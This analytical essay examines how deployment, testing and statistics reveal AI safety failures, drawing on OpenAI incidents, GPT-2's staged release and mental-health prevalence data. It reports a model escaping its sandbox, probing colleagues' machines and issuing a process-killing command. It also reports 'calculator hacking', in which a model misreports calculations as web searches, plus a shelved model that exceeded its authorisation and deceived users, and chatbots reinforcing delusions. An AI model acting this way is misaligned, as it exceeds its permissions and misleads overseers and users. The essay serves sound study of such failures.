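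Incidents like these led OpenAI to pause access, then restore it several weeks before publishing the report. To check its new safeguards, the company reran a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards still missed some actions, all of which OpenAI judged minor. In one case, the model gave a coding tool looser permissions than the job required. In another, it explored machines it had no good reason to visit, and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. It also issued a command that would have killed every process within its reach, but the command timed out.

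The contest incident is unusually good evidence because outsiders can look up the submission and the later entries that cited it. For the scanner incident, readers have to rely on OpenAI's account, though a company has little reason to invent a story that embarrasses it. OpenAI doesn't say how many incidents there were or how many tasks its staff had set, so the report shows that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

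Some readers doubted that OpenAI had discovered much. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on his blog thezvi, praised the company's candour but pointed out that theorists had long predicted that AI systems would break restrictions to finish a task. He also thought the earlier models deserved more attention. Something has already gone wrong if a model looks for a way out of its sandbox, even if it doesn't find one. OpenAI does not say how hard the earlier models had looked. If they had looked at all, some of the evidence was available before the new model arrived, and the new model differed mainly in its persistence and skill. Still, OpenAI learned from the incidents which model would first behave this way and on what task, which it could not have learned from a general prediction.

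Mowshowitz also thought iterative development could work if developers used it to find the problem underlying a failure, but that a developer who patched each new symptom was "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI's diagnosis was partly that the model had simply forgotten its instructions, which he found hard to believe. The incidents cannot settle this, because several explanations fit what the model did.

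The contest incident complicates the lesson OpenAI drew, because by the company's own account it happened "during an internal evaluation". Staff were measuring how well the model could do a piece of research and found the safety failure by accident. Unlike the evaluations that had missed the problem, this one gave the model a long task involving a real contest. The incident therefore supports longer and more realistic tests as much as it supports deployment. Finding the failure did not require public release, since nobody outside the company had access to the model.

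### What outsiders did with GPT-3

The failures that OpenAI described in 2022, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, arose from how people outside the company used its models. OpenAI had first designed its guidelines and detection systems around dangers that research had led it to expect, including political disinformation and malicious software written by Codex, its code-writing model.

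OpenAI reported that it had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse and had underestimated how common others would be. One case is enough to show that a new kind of misuse exists. But to check whether a known kind was more common than expected, readers would need counts, which OpenAI did not publish. It also did not say which of its examples belong to which group. Spam was already well known, so OpenAI was probably surprised by the amount.

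The correction was still useful because OpenAI changed what its detection systems looked for. The company also learned where its policies had gaps, having been slow to deal with some misuse that no clear policy covered. It found that academic test sets left out kinds of output that tended to accompany misuse, such as erotic content, and often used prompts that differed in style from those of real users. It built its own classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, and used them to filter training data for later models. It had filtered GPT-3's training data less strictly than it might have because it had thought of the model as an internal research project.

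OpenAI's staff could not have learned all of this by using GPT-3 themselves, because they had no motive to use it for things like selling dubious medicine. A red team, a group of testers who play the part of attackers, can check whether the model would help a spammer. But to find out how many spammers will turn up and what they will want, a developer needs outside users with their own purposes.

Much of what OpenAI learned in those two years came from limited deployment, so it does not follow that everyone had to have access. InstructGPT, like its predecessor GPT-3, began as a private beta, and the pilot that changed the company's view of long texts involved only a small number of customers. Limited deployment can still expose a model to people the company has not vetted, because customers may build products for others to use, as some of OpenAI's did. OpenAI does not say whether the racist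 role-play came from its customers or from their users.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025, had a fault that was much harder to see. Suppose a user asks for 17.5 per cent of 2,340. The model enters the calculation into its web browser, gets 409.5, and presents this as a web search. The user receives a correct answer with a false account of where it came from. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

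Users were unlikely to report the fault, since they got the right answer and had no reason to inspect the search. To catch it, somebody had to compare the model's browser activity with what it claimed to have done. An ordinary evaluation would not have included that comparison unless its designer had already thought of the fault.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports an analysis of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, a period covering four releases. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment the company found. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, the API, the company's coding tool and any conversation with an attached file, according to the accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating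 Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. The researchers were also looking for new misbehaviour by the model, not new misuse by people, so a novel fraud carried out with ChatGPT's help would not have counted.

After this fault reached the public, OpenAI developed deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers questions from past conversations with an older one. Williams and colleagues report that an automated audit of such answers would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. Ordinary requests were enough to reveal the fault, even though nobody had written them to provoke a particular one.

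The researchers ran this test afterwards, when they already knew there was a fault to find, and they call the result "limited positive evidence" because it rests on a single, relatively common fault. The test questions also came from people who had been talking to a previous model, so OpenAI could have spared GPT-5.1's users the fault only because it had already released a similar model. This partly supports the company's doctrine, since past deployment helped, but it undermines the argument that each new model has to reach the public before its developer can discover what is wrong with it.

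### GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026, concerns about its Astra models led OpenAI to pause parts of its work on the first of them before release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had stopped certain training runs for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It released GPT-6 Astra in September.

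OpenAI had planned to put the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding tool in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not. OpenAI's Saachi Jain said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told users what work it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the model also showed what the company regarded as a high level of deception, and would go beyond a request without checking back. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the discovery to researchers who raised concerns during internal testing.

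Both faults had appeared before. The long-running model had exceeded its instructions, and GPT-5.1 had misreported how it did its sums. OpenAI turned the incidents with the long-running model into new evaluations, and by September, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, it had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. It is plausible that earlier deployments taught the company what to test for, but none of the accounts identifies the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed or explains where they came from. "Internal testing" is also a loose term that might include staff trying the model on their own work.

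The published evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra had a particular failure is thin, consisting of an executive's statement and some newspaper reports, with no transcripts or rates. It is better evidence that a developer can find a disqualifying fault without releasing the model, because OpenAI gave up a planned product over what it had found. The risk in acting on test results is that a model may misbehave because the test is artificial, and might never do the same for a customer. That doubt does not apply to the contest incident, in which the model's work appeared on a public website.

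Tests like these can justify stopping a model more easily than releasing one. In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical safety report on the model it did release, OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Which discoveries need the public

Internal deployment is a good way to find out what a model does on long, real tasks. The staff know what they asked for and can recognise a strange result, and the company can withdraw the model in an afternoon without cutting off customers. But the staff of an AI company are unusual users. Most are technically skilled, they could lose their jobs for misusing the model, and few are likely to rely on an unreleased model for company every night for half a year.

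Developers need outsiders to discover new forms of misuse. A limited deployment will reveal some, as GPT-3's did, but people who intend fraud may not apply for a private beta or may be rejected. Wider access admits people whom vetting would have kept out and gives them time to learn what the safeguards allow.

Slow effects on users are the other strong candidate for failures that testing misses. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered people absurdly. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post that its author describes as "banged out furiously over the course of an afternoon", blames the flattery on training that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also says that even after the withdrawal, GPT-4o appears to have been a major driver of delusional episodes and of suicides that chatbots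 had encouraged.

A tester could have found the flattery without millions of users, by describing a foolish business plan to the model and seeing whether it called the plan brilliant. The effects on people are harder to test. A tester can invent a character in distress and read the model's replies, but that doesn't show whether a real person would get worse over three months. A long study with volunteers would reveal more, though researchers would probably screen out the people most at risk, for good ethical reasons. A public deployment includes those people, whether or not anyone is studying them.

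A single case proves less about harms of this kind, however. A transcript can show that the model encouraged a delusion, but it cannot easily show that the model caused it, because a person who is becoming ill may turn to a chatbot because of the illness. "Appears" is therefore the right word in the forum post. Public deployment can alert a developer to such a harm, but showing that the model caused it requires a comparison, as does showing that a repair worked.

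OpenAI's own data contain a smaller but better measured example. One category its automated graders track is "emotional reliance" on the chatbot, which accounted for 12.6 of every 100,000 answers under GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues' simulation forecast that the rate would fall slightly to 10.6 with GPT-5.4, but after the model's release in March 2026 they found that it had risen to 32.1.

Emotional reliance may have risen because users grew attached to the new model over many exchanges. The simulation could not have captured this, because it generated one new answer at a time, in conversations that people had held with the older model. But Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between their simulated version of ChatGPT and the real one, and simulating several exchanges in a row had brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments. A better simulation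 might have predicted the rise. Emotional reliance was already on OpenAI's list, so public use revealed an increase in a known problem rather than a new one. Still, the company measured that increase only once the public was using the model.

The two kinds of deployment also differ in who is harmed by the failures they reveal. When the long-running model left its sandbox, OpenAI lost control of a research result, whereas a chatbot that worsens someone's delusions harms the same person whose conversations reveal the problem. A developer that justifies a public release by what it will learn should therefore be able to name something it could not have learned from its staff, a vetted group of customers or a replay of old conversations. New misuse and slow effects on users can meet that condition, but a tendency to break out of sandboxes does not, because OpenAI found it without releasing the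 model.

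## Rare harms and what a quiet deployment shows

OpenAI learned that its long-running model would leave a sandbox when the model did so. Far more often, a developer reviews its production traffic and finds no serious failure. Such a clean record can show less than it seems to, yet both companies and their critics draw conclusions from it.

### The rule of three

Surgeons faced this question in the early 1990s, when keyhole surgery was spreading and some teams reported that none of their patients had died or had a complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded them of the rule of three in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). The statistician Hanley had explained this formula in 1983.

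Suppose every conversation with a chatbot has the same probability p of containing a particular failure. The chance that one conversation is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent conversations are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

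(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval that starts at zero, so the true rate may be far below it. The approximation works well even for small samples. For 20 patients, the rule gives 15 per cent and the exact answer is 14 per cent.

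Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the surgeons had reported an injury to a major blood vessel that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in some series and 120 in 1,000 in others.

If a chatbot has a million conversations without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about three per million. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. If each of them had one conversation a week, that rate would produce about 3,000 failures a week.

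The same arithmetic gives the chance that a developer will see a failure of known rarity. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a million is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 9.5 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, the developer would have to examine 30 million conversations. Yet the failure would happen about a hundred times a week in a service with a billion weekly conversations.

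### Miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives the required distance, 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

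Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles by themselves between 2009 and 2015 without a death. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times that of human drivers.

The 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if driverless cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a developer would need 11 billion miles to have a good chance of proving it, which would take the same hundred cars about five centuries. The death rate for human drivers also keeps falling, if only because their cars are getting safer. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars match the human record. Their report concludes that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and also need other kinds of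 evidence.

This calculation uses only a car's mileage and ignores anything else known about it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety specialists, one researcher objected that nobody would develop a vehicle without extensive precautions. He and his colleagues had therefore asked how much the driving adds to what its developers could claim beforehand.

A quiet deployment may add very little evidence about a rare failure. Suppose that, after testing, a developer thinks it equally likely that a certain failure occurs once in ten million conversations or never occurs. A million conversations without the failure would happen about 90 per cent of the time if the failure exists and every time if it does not, so seeing them should lower the developer's estimate that it exists from 50 per cent to about 47.5 per cent. After 30 million conversations without the failure,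 the estimate would be down to about 5 per cent.

### Independence, change and detection

A large AI company can collect a million conversations in less than an hour, so it can gather a large sample far more easily than a carmaker can. But the rule of three assumes that trials are independent, that conditions stay the same and that every failure is detected. These assumptions seldom hold for deployed AI systems.

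Suppose the million conversations come from 10,000 people who have a hundred each, and the chatbot harms only people prone to delusions. Whether a conversation goes wrong then depends mainly on who is having it. The developer has in effect observed 10,000 people, so under the rule, up to three in 10,000 users, or 300 in every million, could be at risk. Deliberate misuse fits the assumption even less well because attackers learn from one another. A trick for defeating a safeguard might not appear for a year and then appear thousands of times in the week after somebody publishes it, so the developer could not infer a steady rate from the year without it.

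Developers change the conditions of deployment when they replace a model. If a company does this every month, only about 83,000 of a year's million conversations will have been with the current model, and those alone give a ceiling of 36 failures per million. The older conversations are still some evidence about the new model if it closely resembles its predecessors. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune he thought iterative deployment worked best when a company released models very often and changed little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI could always do so (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

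If a detector catches only a share s of real failures (its sensitivity), the developer sees failures at a rate of sp instead of p, so a clean record shows only that p is at most 3/(sn). With a detector that catches half of all failures, a million clean conversations are consistent with up to six failures per million instead of three. The chance of noticing the failure that occurs once in ten million conversations falls from about 9.5 per cent to about 5. If the detector catches one failure in a hundred, the upper limit rises to 300 per million.

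A developer can estimate sensitivity by planting known failures and counting how many the detector finds. If it plants 20 and the detector finds 10, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 27 to 73 per cent, so the ceiling could be from about four to eleven per million. The developer can also plant only failures that somebody has thought of. A detector may have almost no sensitivity to a fault nobody built it to look for, as with calculator hacking, or to one that the model conceals, in which case a clean record sets no useful limit on how often the fault occurs.

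Medical researchers have learned to ask whether a study could have detected a harm before they calculate how common that harm could be. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing evidence on side effects, recommends asking two questions of any study that found none: how thoroughly did the researchers look, and how many patients did they study, for how long? Duration matters for chatbots too, since a month of use with no observed harm cannot rule out a harm that takes three months to develop. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that official guidance also advises drug companies against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

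At OpenAI, people do part of the searching. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. When a team is that far behind, it may report few cases because it has too few people to read the messages.

### GPT-2's quiet release

GPT-2 is the best-known model whose developer feared serious misuse and then saw none. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases gave the company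 time to analyse risks and benefits as model size increased.

During those nine months, OpenAI watched public online forums for signs of misuse and talked to other groups that had built similar models. It also let four research organisations study the full model before its release. In August OpenAI said a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version it had just published, might change its plan to release the rest, but neither did. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for either, and no actual cases.

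One of OpenAI's partners, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. It trained versions of the model on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material. OpenAI therefore knew that this misuse was possible, but had not seen anyone attempt it.

The rule of three cannot give an upper limit on the rate of misuse here, because nobody knows how often people used the model or how likely misuse was to be noticed. People downloaded GPT-2 and ran it on their own machines, so OpenAI could not count what they wrote with it. Spammers had no reason to say on a forum that they were using it, and their output would have been hard to recognise. OpenAI's software identified about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but the company thought that a detector in real use would need to be at least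 99.9 per cent accurate. OpenAI acknowledged in November that it could not be aware of all threats, and cautioned in its longer report that finding no misuse did not rule it out, since state-level actors are hard to observe.

Comparing the versions gave the company firmer grounds for releasing the full model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from each version. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one, so releasing it seemed to add little to what people could already download.

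In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI described the episode as an example of "outsized caution" and attributed that caution to the old belief that AI would advance in a sudden leap. Many researchers had made a similar complaint in 2019. Some thought the company had exaggerated the danger, and others suspected a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni then headed the Allen Institute for AI, which had adopted a staged release for one of its own models. He applauded OpenAI's intentions but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", MIT Technology Review reported.

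Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, thought the company was rewriting its history. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, a TechCrunch article from March 2025, quotes his reply. He wrote that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap, and that releasing in stages and sharing lessons at each one was an early form of iterative deployment. He conceded that publishing everything at once would probably have been fine, "but that doesn't mean it was responsible" given what people knew then. He was more worried about the next decision, because he feared that OpenAI was coming to regard concerns as alarmist unless someone had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers".

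Both sides had a stake, since Brundage was defending his own work and OpenAI was defending its current policy. But Brundage has the better argument on whether the caution was excessive. Suppose that in February 2019 one forecaster put the chance of serious misuse over the next year at 10 per cent and another put it at 1 per cent. The first would have given a quiet year a 90 per cent chance and the second 99 per cent, so a quiet year gives hardly any reason to prefer one forecast to the other. Yet a 10 per cent chance of serious harm might well justify a nine-month delay, while a 1 per cent chance might not.

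OpenAI's reading would need a longer record to support it. Suppose developers had warned of a 10 per cent chance of harm from each of twenty models, and all twenty had proved harmless. If the warnings were accurate, the chance of that was only about 12 per cent, so the developers were either quite lucky or too anxious. OpenAI's caution may also have helped to prevent harm, though the effect was probably small, because by August 2019 the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

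Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Brundage in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), a post on his blog, thezvi. He wrote that the worries look silly now, "but that's hindsight", and that the point of iterative deployment is to test such worries while the developer can still turn the model off. This applied only partly to GPT-2, because OpenAI could withhold the next version but could not recall one that people had already downloaded.

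For nine months, people monitoring public places saw no conspicuous misuse of GPT-2, which is some reason to think that a model of that ability was not very useful to wrongdoers in 2019. That lack of visible misuse was a poor guide to GPT-3, which hundreds of actors tried to misuse. GPT-3 was more capable, but OpenAI could also detect misuse better because it could watch what customers did through the API.

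### Rare for each user, common in total

Some harms affect a tiny share of users but still involve a great many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of users who show signs of a mental-health emergency or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied those shares to the service's 800 million weekly users to work out how many people were involved.

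| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows overlap.

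To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of conversation and how the model should respond, and asked outside clinicians to review them. It then searched production traffic for matching conversations. The company warned that the results could change significantly as its methods improved, because small differences in measurement have large effects when cases are so rare.

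If 70 of 100,000 users show real signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users will flag 56 real cases and about ten false ones. The total of 66 is close to the true number of 70. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 instead, it will flag about 100 false cases, and the total of 156 will be more than twice the true number. In both cases, the detector classifies more than 99.8 per cent of users correctly. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but its post gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell whether the published shares are too high or too low.

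These shares also don't measure harm done by ChatGPT, since any service with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are psychotic or suicidal. OpenAI can, however, count bad replies to these users. It estimated that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65 per cent in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. It reported the same reduction for suicide and self-harm, and a reduction of about 80 per cent for emotional reliance. It did not publish the rates themselves. A 65 per cent cut could mean a fall from 20 per cent of replies to 7 per cent, or from 2 per cent to 0.7 per cent, and the first would leave ten times as many bad replies as the second.

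In a separate review of more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, psychiatrists and psychologists found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. These reductions are smaller than those OpenAI reported from production traffic, even though the clinicians compared the new model with an older one. OpenAI had earlier said that the original GPT-5 gave at least 25 per cent fewer poor replies in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o, and a further cut of 65 per cent would bring the total to about 74 per cent. The clinicians saw only hard cases, so the figures need not conflict, but the headline number probably overstates the improvement that a user in serious trouble would notice.

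The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 per cent of replies, which OpenAI calls "fair". How good that is depends on how many replies they marked undesirable. Two raters who each marked half the replies undesirable at random would agree 50 per cent of the time. If they each marked a fifth at random, they would agree 68 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent would be barely better than chance.

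OpenAI's automated tests showed the largest gains. The updated model met the guidelines in 92 per cent of more than 1,000 hard conversations about mental health, compared with 27 per cent for the previous GPT-5. According to an addendum to the model's safety report, OpenAI built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. Almost any successor will look better on a test built from an earlier model's failures, and OpenAI warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary traffic.

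In 2026 OpenAI turned to dangers that a count of single messages would miss. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes requests that look harmless unless the reader knows what the same person said earlier, perhaps in a different conversation. ChatGPT can now keep short, temporary notes about such warning signs. OpenAI reported that in internal tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16 per cent where the user might harm others. It gave no new estimate of prevalence. Williams and colleagues measured a rise in emotional reliance after GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, which suggests that the improvement of October 2025 may not have lasted.

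Evidence is also beginning to come from outside the company. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) disclosed that a California court had combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into a single proceeding, which may let independent experts examine individual conversations. In March, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported an analysis in which chatbots had frequently reinforced users' delusional and even dangerous beliefs. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) described a study at a large medical centre, where 61 per cent of the patients with what the press calls "AI psychosis" were having their first psychotic episode. To tell whether people in a first episode are especially vulnerable to chatbots, one would also need to know what share of the centre's other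 psychosis patients were in a first episode.

Neither study can give a rate for ChatGPT's users, because both began with people who were already ill. But a hospital can find patients OpenAI's software would miss, including those whose messages looked ordinary and those who had stopped using ChatGPT by the time they fell ill.

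## Why an improved second version does not show what improved it

When OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025, it reported 65 per cent fewer poor replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Even if the drop was real, the update may not have caused it, because the users, the tests and the other safeguards may have changed in the same weeks.

*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963), a work from education research, gives the standard account of what can go wrong with such comparisons. In the simplest kind, researchers measure one group, give it a treatment and measure it again. Campbell and Stanley presented this design as a "bad example", worth using only when nothing better was possible. Physical scientists can often rely on it because they can isolate an experiment from outside influences. The engineers who forced the cancellation tool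 to time out could rely on it too, since only the timeout changed in their copy of the chatbot. A company that updates a chatbot in public cannot isolate the update from outside influences in this way.

### Other explanations for a fall

An outside event may have caused the improvement, a threat that Campbell and Stanley call "history". In 1940, Collier studied how reading Nazi propaganda changed students' attitudes. France fell while they were reading it, and the news probably changed their attitudes more than the propaganda did. Chatbot users also react to news, and their habits vary with the time of year. Williams and colleagues sampled GPT-5.1's conversations from 12 November to 9 December 2025 and GPT-5.2's from 11 December to 31 January. Any difference between the two models' failure rates could therefore come partly from comparing late autumn with a period that includes Christmas.

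People also change because time passes. Campbell and Stanley call this maturation, and their examples are pupils who grow older, hungrier or more bored between two tests. After a few months with a chatbot, users phrase requests more clearly and stop asking for things it does badly, so complaints fall even if the model stays the same. Attackers gain skill too, which could hide a real improvement in the model.

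Taking one test can affect the result of the next. People new to intelligence tests typically score three to five points higher on their second attempt, without any teaching in between. A model keeps no memory of a test, but the questions may end up in the next version's training data, and that version will then score better without behaving better in use. Measurement can also change what users do. If a company adds a button for reporting whether the chatbot did what it claimed, some users will start to check.

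A change in how failures are measured can lower the reported failure rate by itself. If a company's grading software catches 80 per cent of real failures and its replacement catches 60 per cent, the reported rate drops by a quarter even though the model behaves exactly as before. Campbell and Stanley suggest shuffling together essays written before and after a lesson and marking them without knowing which came first. An AI company can similarly use the same grader on conversations from both versions. OpenAI had changed its graders since it released GPT-5, so Williams and colleagues used recalculated GPT-5 scores on the company's set of difficult prompts when they compared the model with its successors.

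Regression to the mean is harder to spot. Campbell and Stanley imagine a class whose average score is 10 on two tests, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The pupils who scored 7 on the first test will average 8.5 on the second, even though nobody has learned anything, because some of them were unlucky the first time. Companies tend to act when things look worst, so they can mistake a similar rebound for an improvement. A failure that occurs 20 times in an average week will occur 30 or more times in about one week a year by chance alone. If engineers introduce a repair after that week, the count will probably fall by about a third even if the repair is useless. OpenAI's difficult prompts carry a similar risk because they come from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. A model's answers vary between runs, so some of those failures would not recur even with the same model.

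The remaining threats concern who is in each group. The first people to try a new version are often volunteers, who may be more skilled or more forgiving than everyone else. Users may also leave between versions. If the subscription chatbot keeps wrongly telling customers of one unreliable gym that it has cancelled their memberships, those customers may stop using it. The rate of false confirmations then falls because the people most affected by them have left.

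### When the mix of tasks changes

A company can make every part of its service worse and still report a large overall improvement. Suppose people use an AI system for ordinary chats and for agent tasks, in which it acts on their behalf, such as booking a trip. The failure rates are per 10,000 uses.

| | Failures in chats | Failures in agent tasks | Share of use that is chat | Failures in all use |
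|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1 | 50 | 90% | 5.9 |
| Version B | 1.2 | 60 | 98% | 2.4 |

Version A's overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9. Version B's is 0.98 × 1.2 + 0.02 × 60 = 2.376. Both kinds of use became 20 per cent more dangerous, yet the overall rate fell by about 60 per cent because the safer kind grew from 90 to 98 per cent of use. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

The shift can happen without anyone giving up the risky tasks. Suppose the company opened a free service when it released version B. Agent tasks stayed at one million a month, while chats rose from 9 million to 49 million. Total failures then roughly doubled, from 5,900 to about 11,900, even though the overall failure rate fell.

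To correct for the shift, the company can apply version B's failure rates to version A's mix of use. This gives 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 60 = 7.08 failures per 10,000, which is correctly 20 per cent worse than version A. But the correction works only for categories the company has recorded. If it hasn't recorded the topics of chats, the correction will miss a shift from homework help to health questions.

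OpenAI's data show that such shifts can be large. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the same simulated environment on conversations from its predecessor's deployment and on conversations from its own. In the category with the biggest gap, one failure rate was about 2.5 times the other. Only the conversations differed between the two runs, so apart from chance, they caused the gap.

Tests can show an improvement even when failures in production increase. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate for sexual content that OpenAI prohibits fell from 6.6 to 3.9 per cent on the company's difficult prompts, and the deployment simulation also predicted a fall. An engineer who looked only at these tests would have concluded that the new model was an improvement, but in production traffic the rate rose from 53 to about 89 per 100,000 answers. Users may have been making different requests over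 the holidays, or the simulation may have differed from the real ChatGPT in some important way.

### Variation within one deployment

Failure rates also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked them weekly across three deployments of GPT-5 models. In the typical category, the rate varied more within a deployment than between deployments. Above the 75th percentile, the reverse was true, and the largest changes came with a new model. A modest fall after an update may therefore be ordinary variation, while a fivefold change is probably at least partly due to the update.

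Some of the week-to-week change is probably due to chance. The researchers' sample from GPT-5.1 averaged about 50,000 conversations a week, and unsafe answers about self-harm occurred in 5.5 per 100,000. That is about three cases a week, so a change from one case one week to five the next would not be unusual.

The researchers warn that OpenAI's own changes also confound their comparison. During a deployment, the company updated the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation) and made other adjustments. GPT-5.1 may therefore have been a slightly different product in its fourth week than in its first, and some of the variation within a deployment may have come from these changes rather than from users. In either case, there is no fixed baseline from which to measure an improvement.

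The rates for hateful content show how easily this could mislead a developer. They were 11.4 per 100,000 answers with GPT-5, 38.0 with GPT-5.1, 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and 39.0 with GPT-5.4. If a company had introduced a new safeguard with GPT-5.2, it could have announced that hateful answers had fallen by half, but with GPT-5.4 the rate returned to about its GPT-5.1 level.

### The repairs of July 2026

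OpenAI created new evaluations, trained the long-running model further, added a monitor and gave users more control, all before it restored access. If the model then behaved better in use, any of these changes could have been responsible, alone or in combination.

OpenAI nonetheless credits particular changes. It reports that better performance on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in production, and that training the model to remember its instructions kept it aligned for longer. The company may have compared the model with and without the memory training, which would be a sound way to test the second claim. It published no figures for either claim, so readers cannot judge how large the effects were.

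The company's replay of tasks on which the model had misbehaved is better evidence, but only that the new safeguards catch more misaligned actions. They caught considerably more than before, and because the tasks were roughly the same, a change in the mix of work cannot explain the result.

Regression to the mean may still explain part of the improvement. OpenAI chose these tasks because the model had behaved badly on them, and it notes that the model would not necessarily attempt the same thing again, partly because of randomness. The model would probably have behaved less badly in some of the reruns even with the old safeguards. To find out how many, OpenAI would have to rerun each task many times with the old safeguards as well.

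With a few more runs of this kind, OpenAI could also separate the effect of the retraining from that of the monitor. To take invented figures, suppose the original model completed a serious unauthorised action in 40 per cent of runs without the monitor and 8 per cent with it, while the retrained model did so in 30 per cent without it and 6 per cent with it. The monitor would have reduced these failures by four-fifths and the retraining by a quarter. The experiment is feasible because it needs only sealed copies of the tasks and enough computing time.

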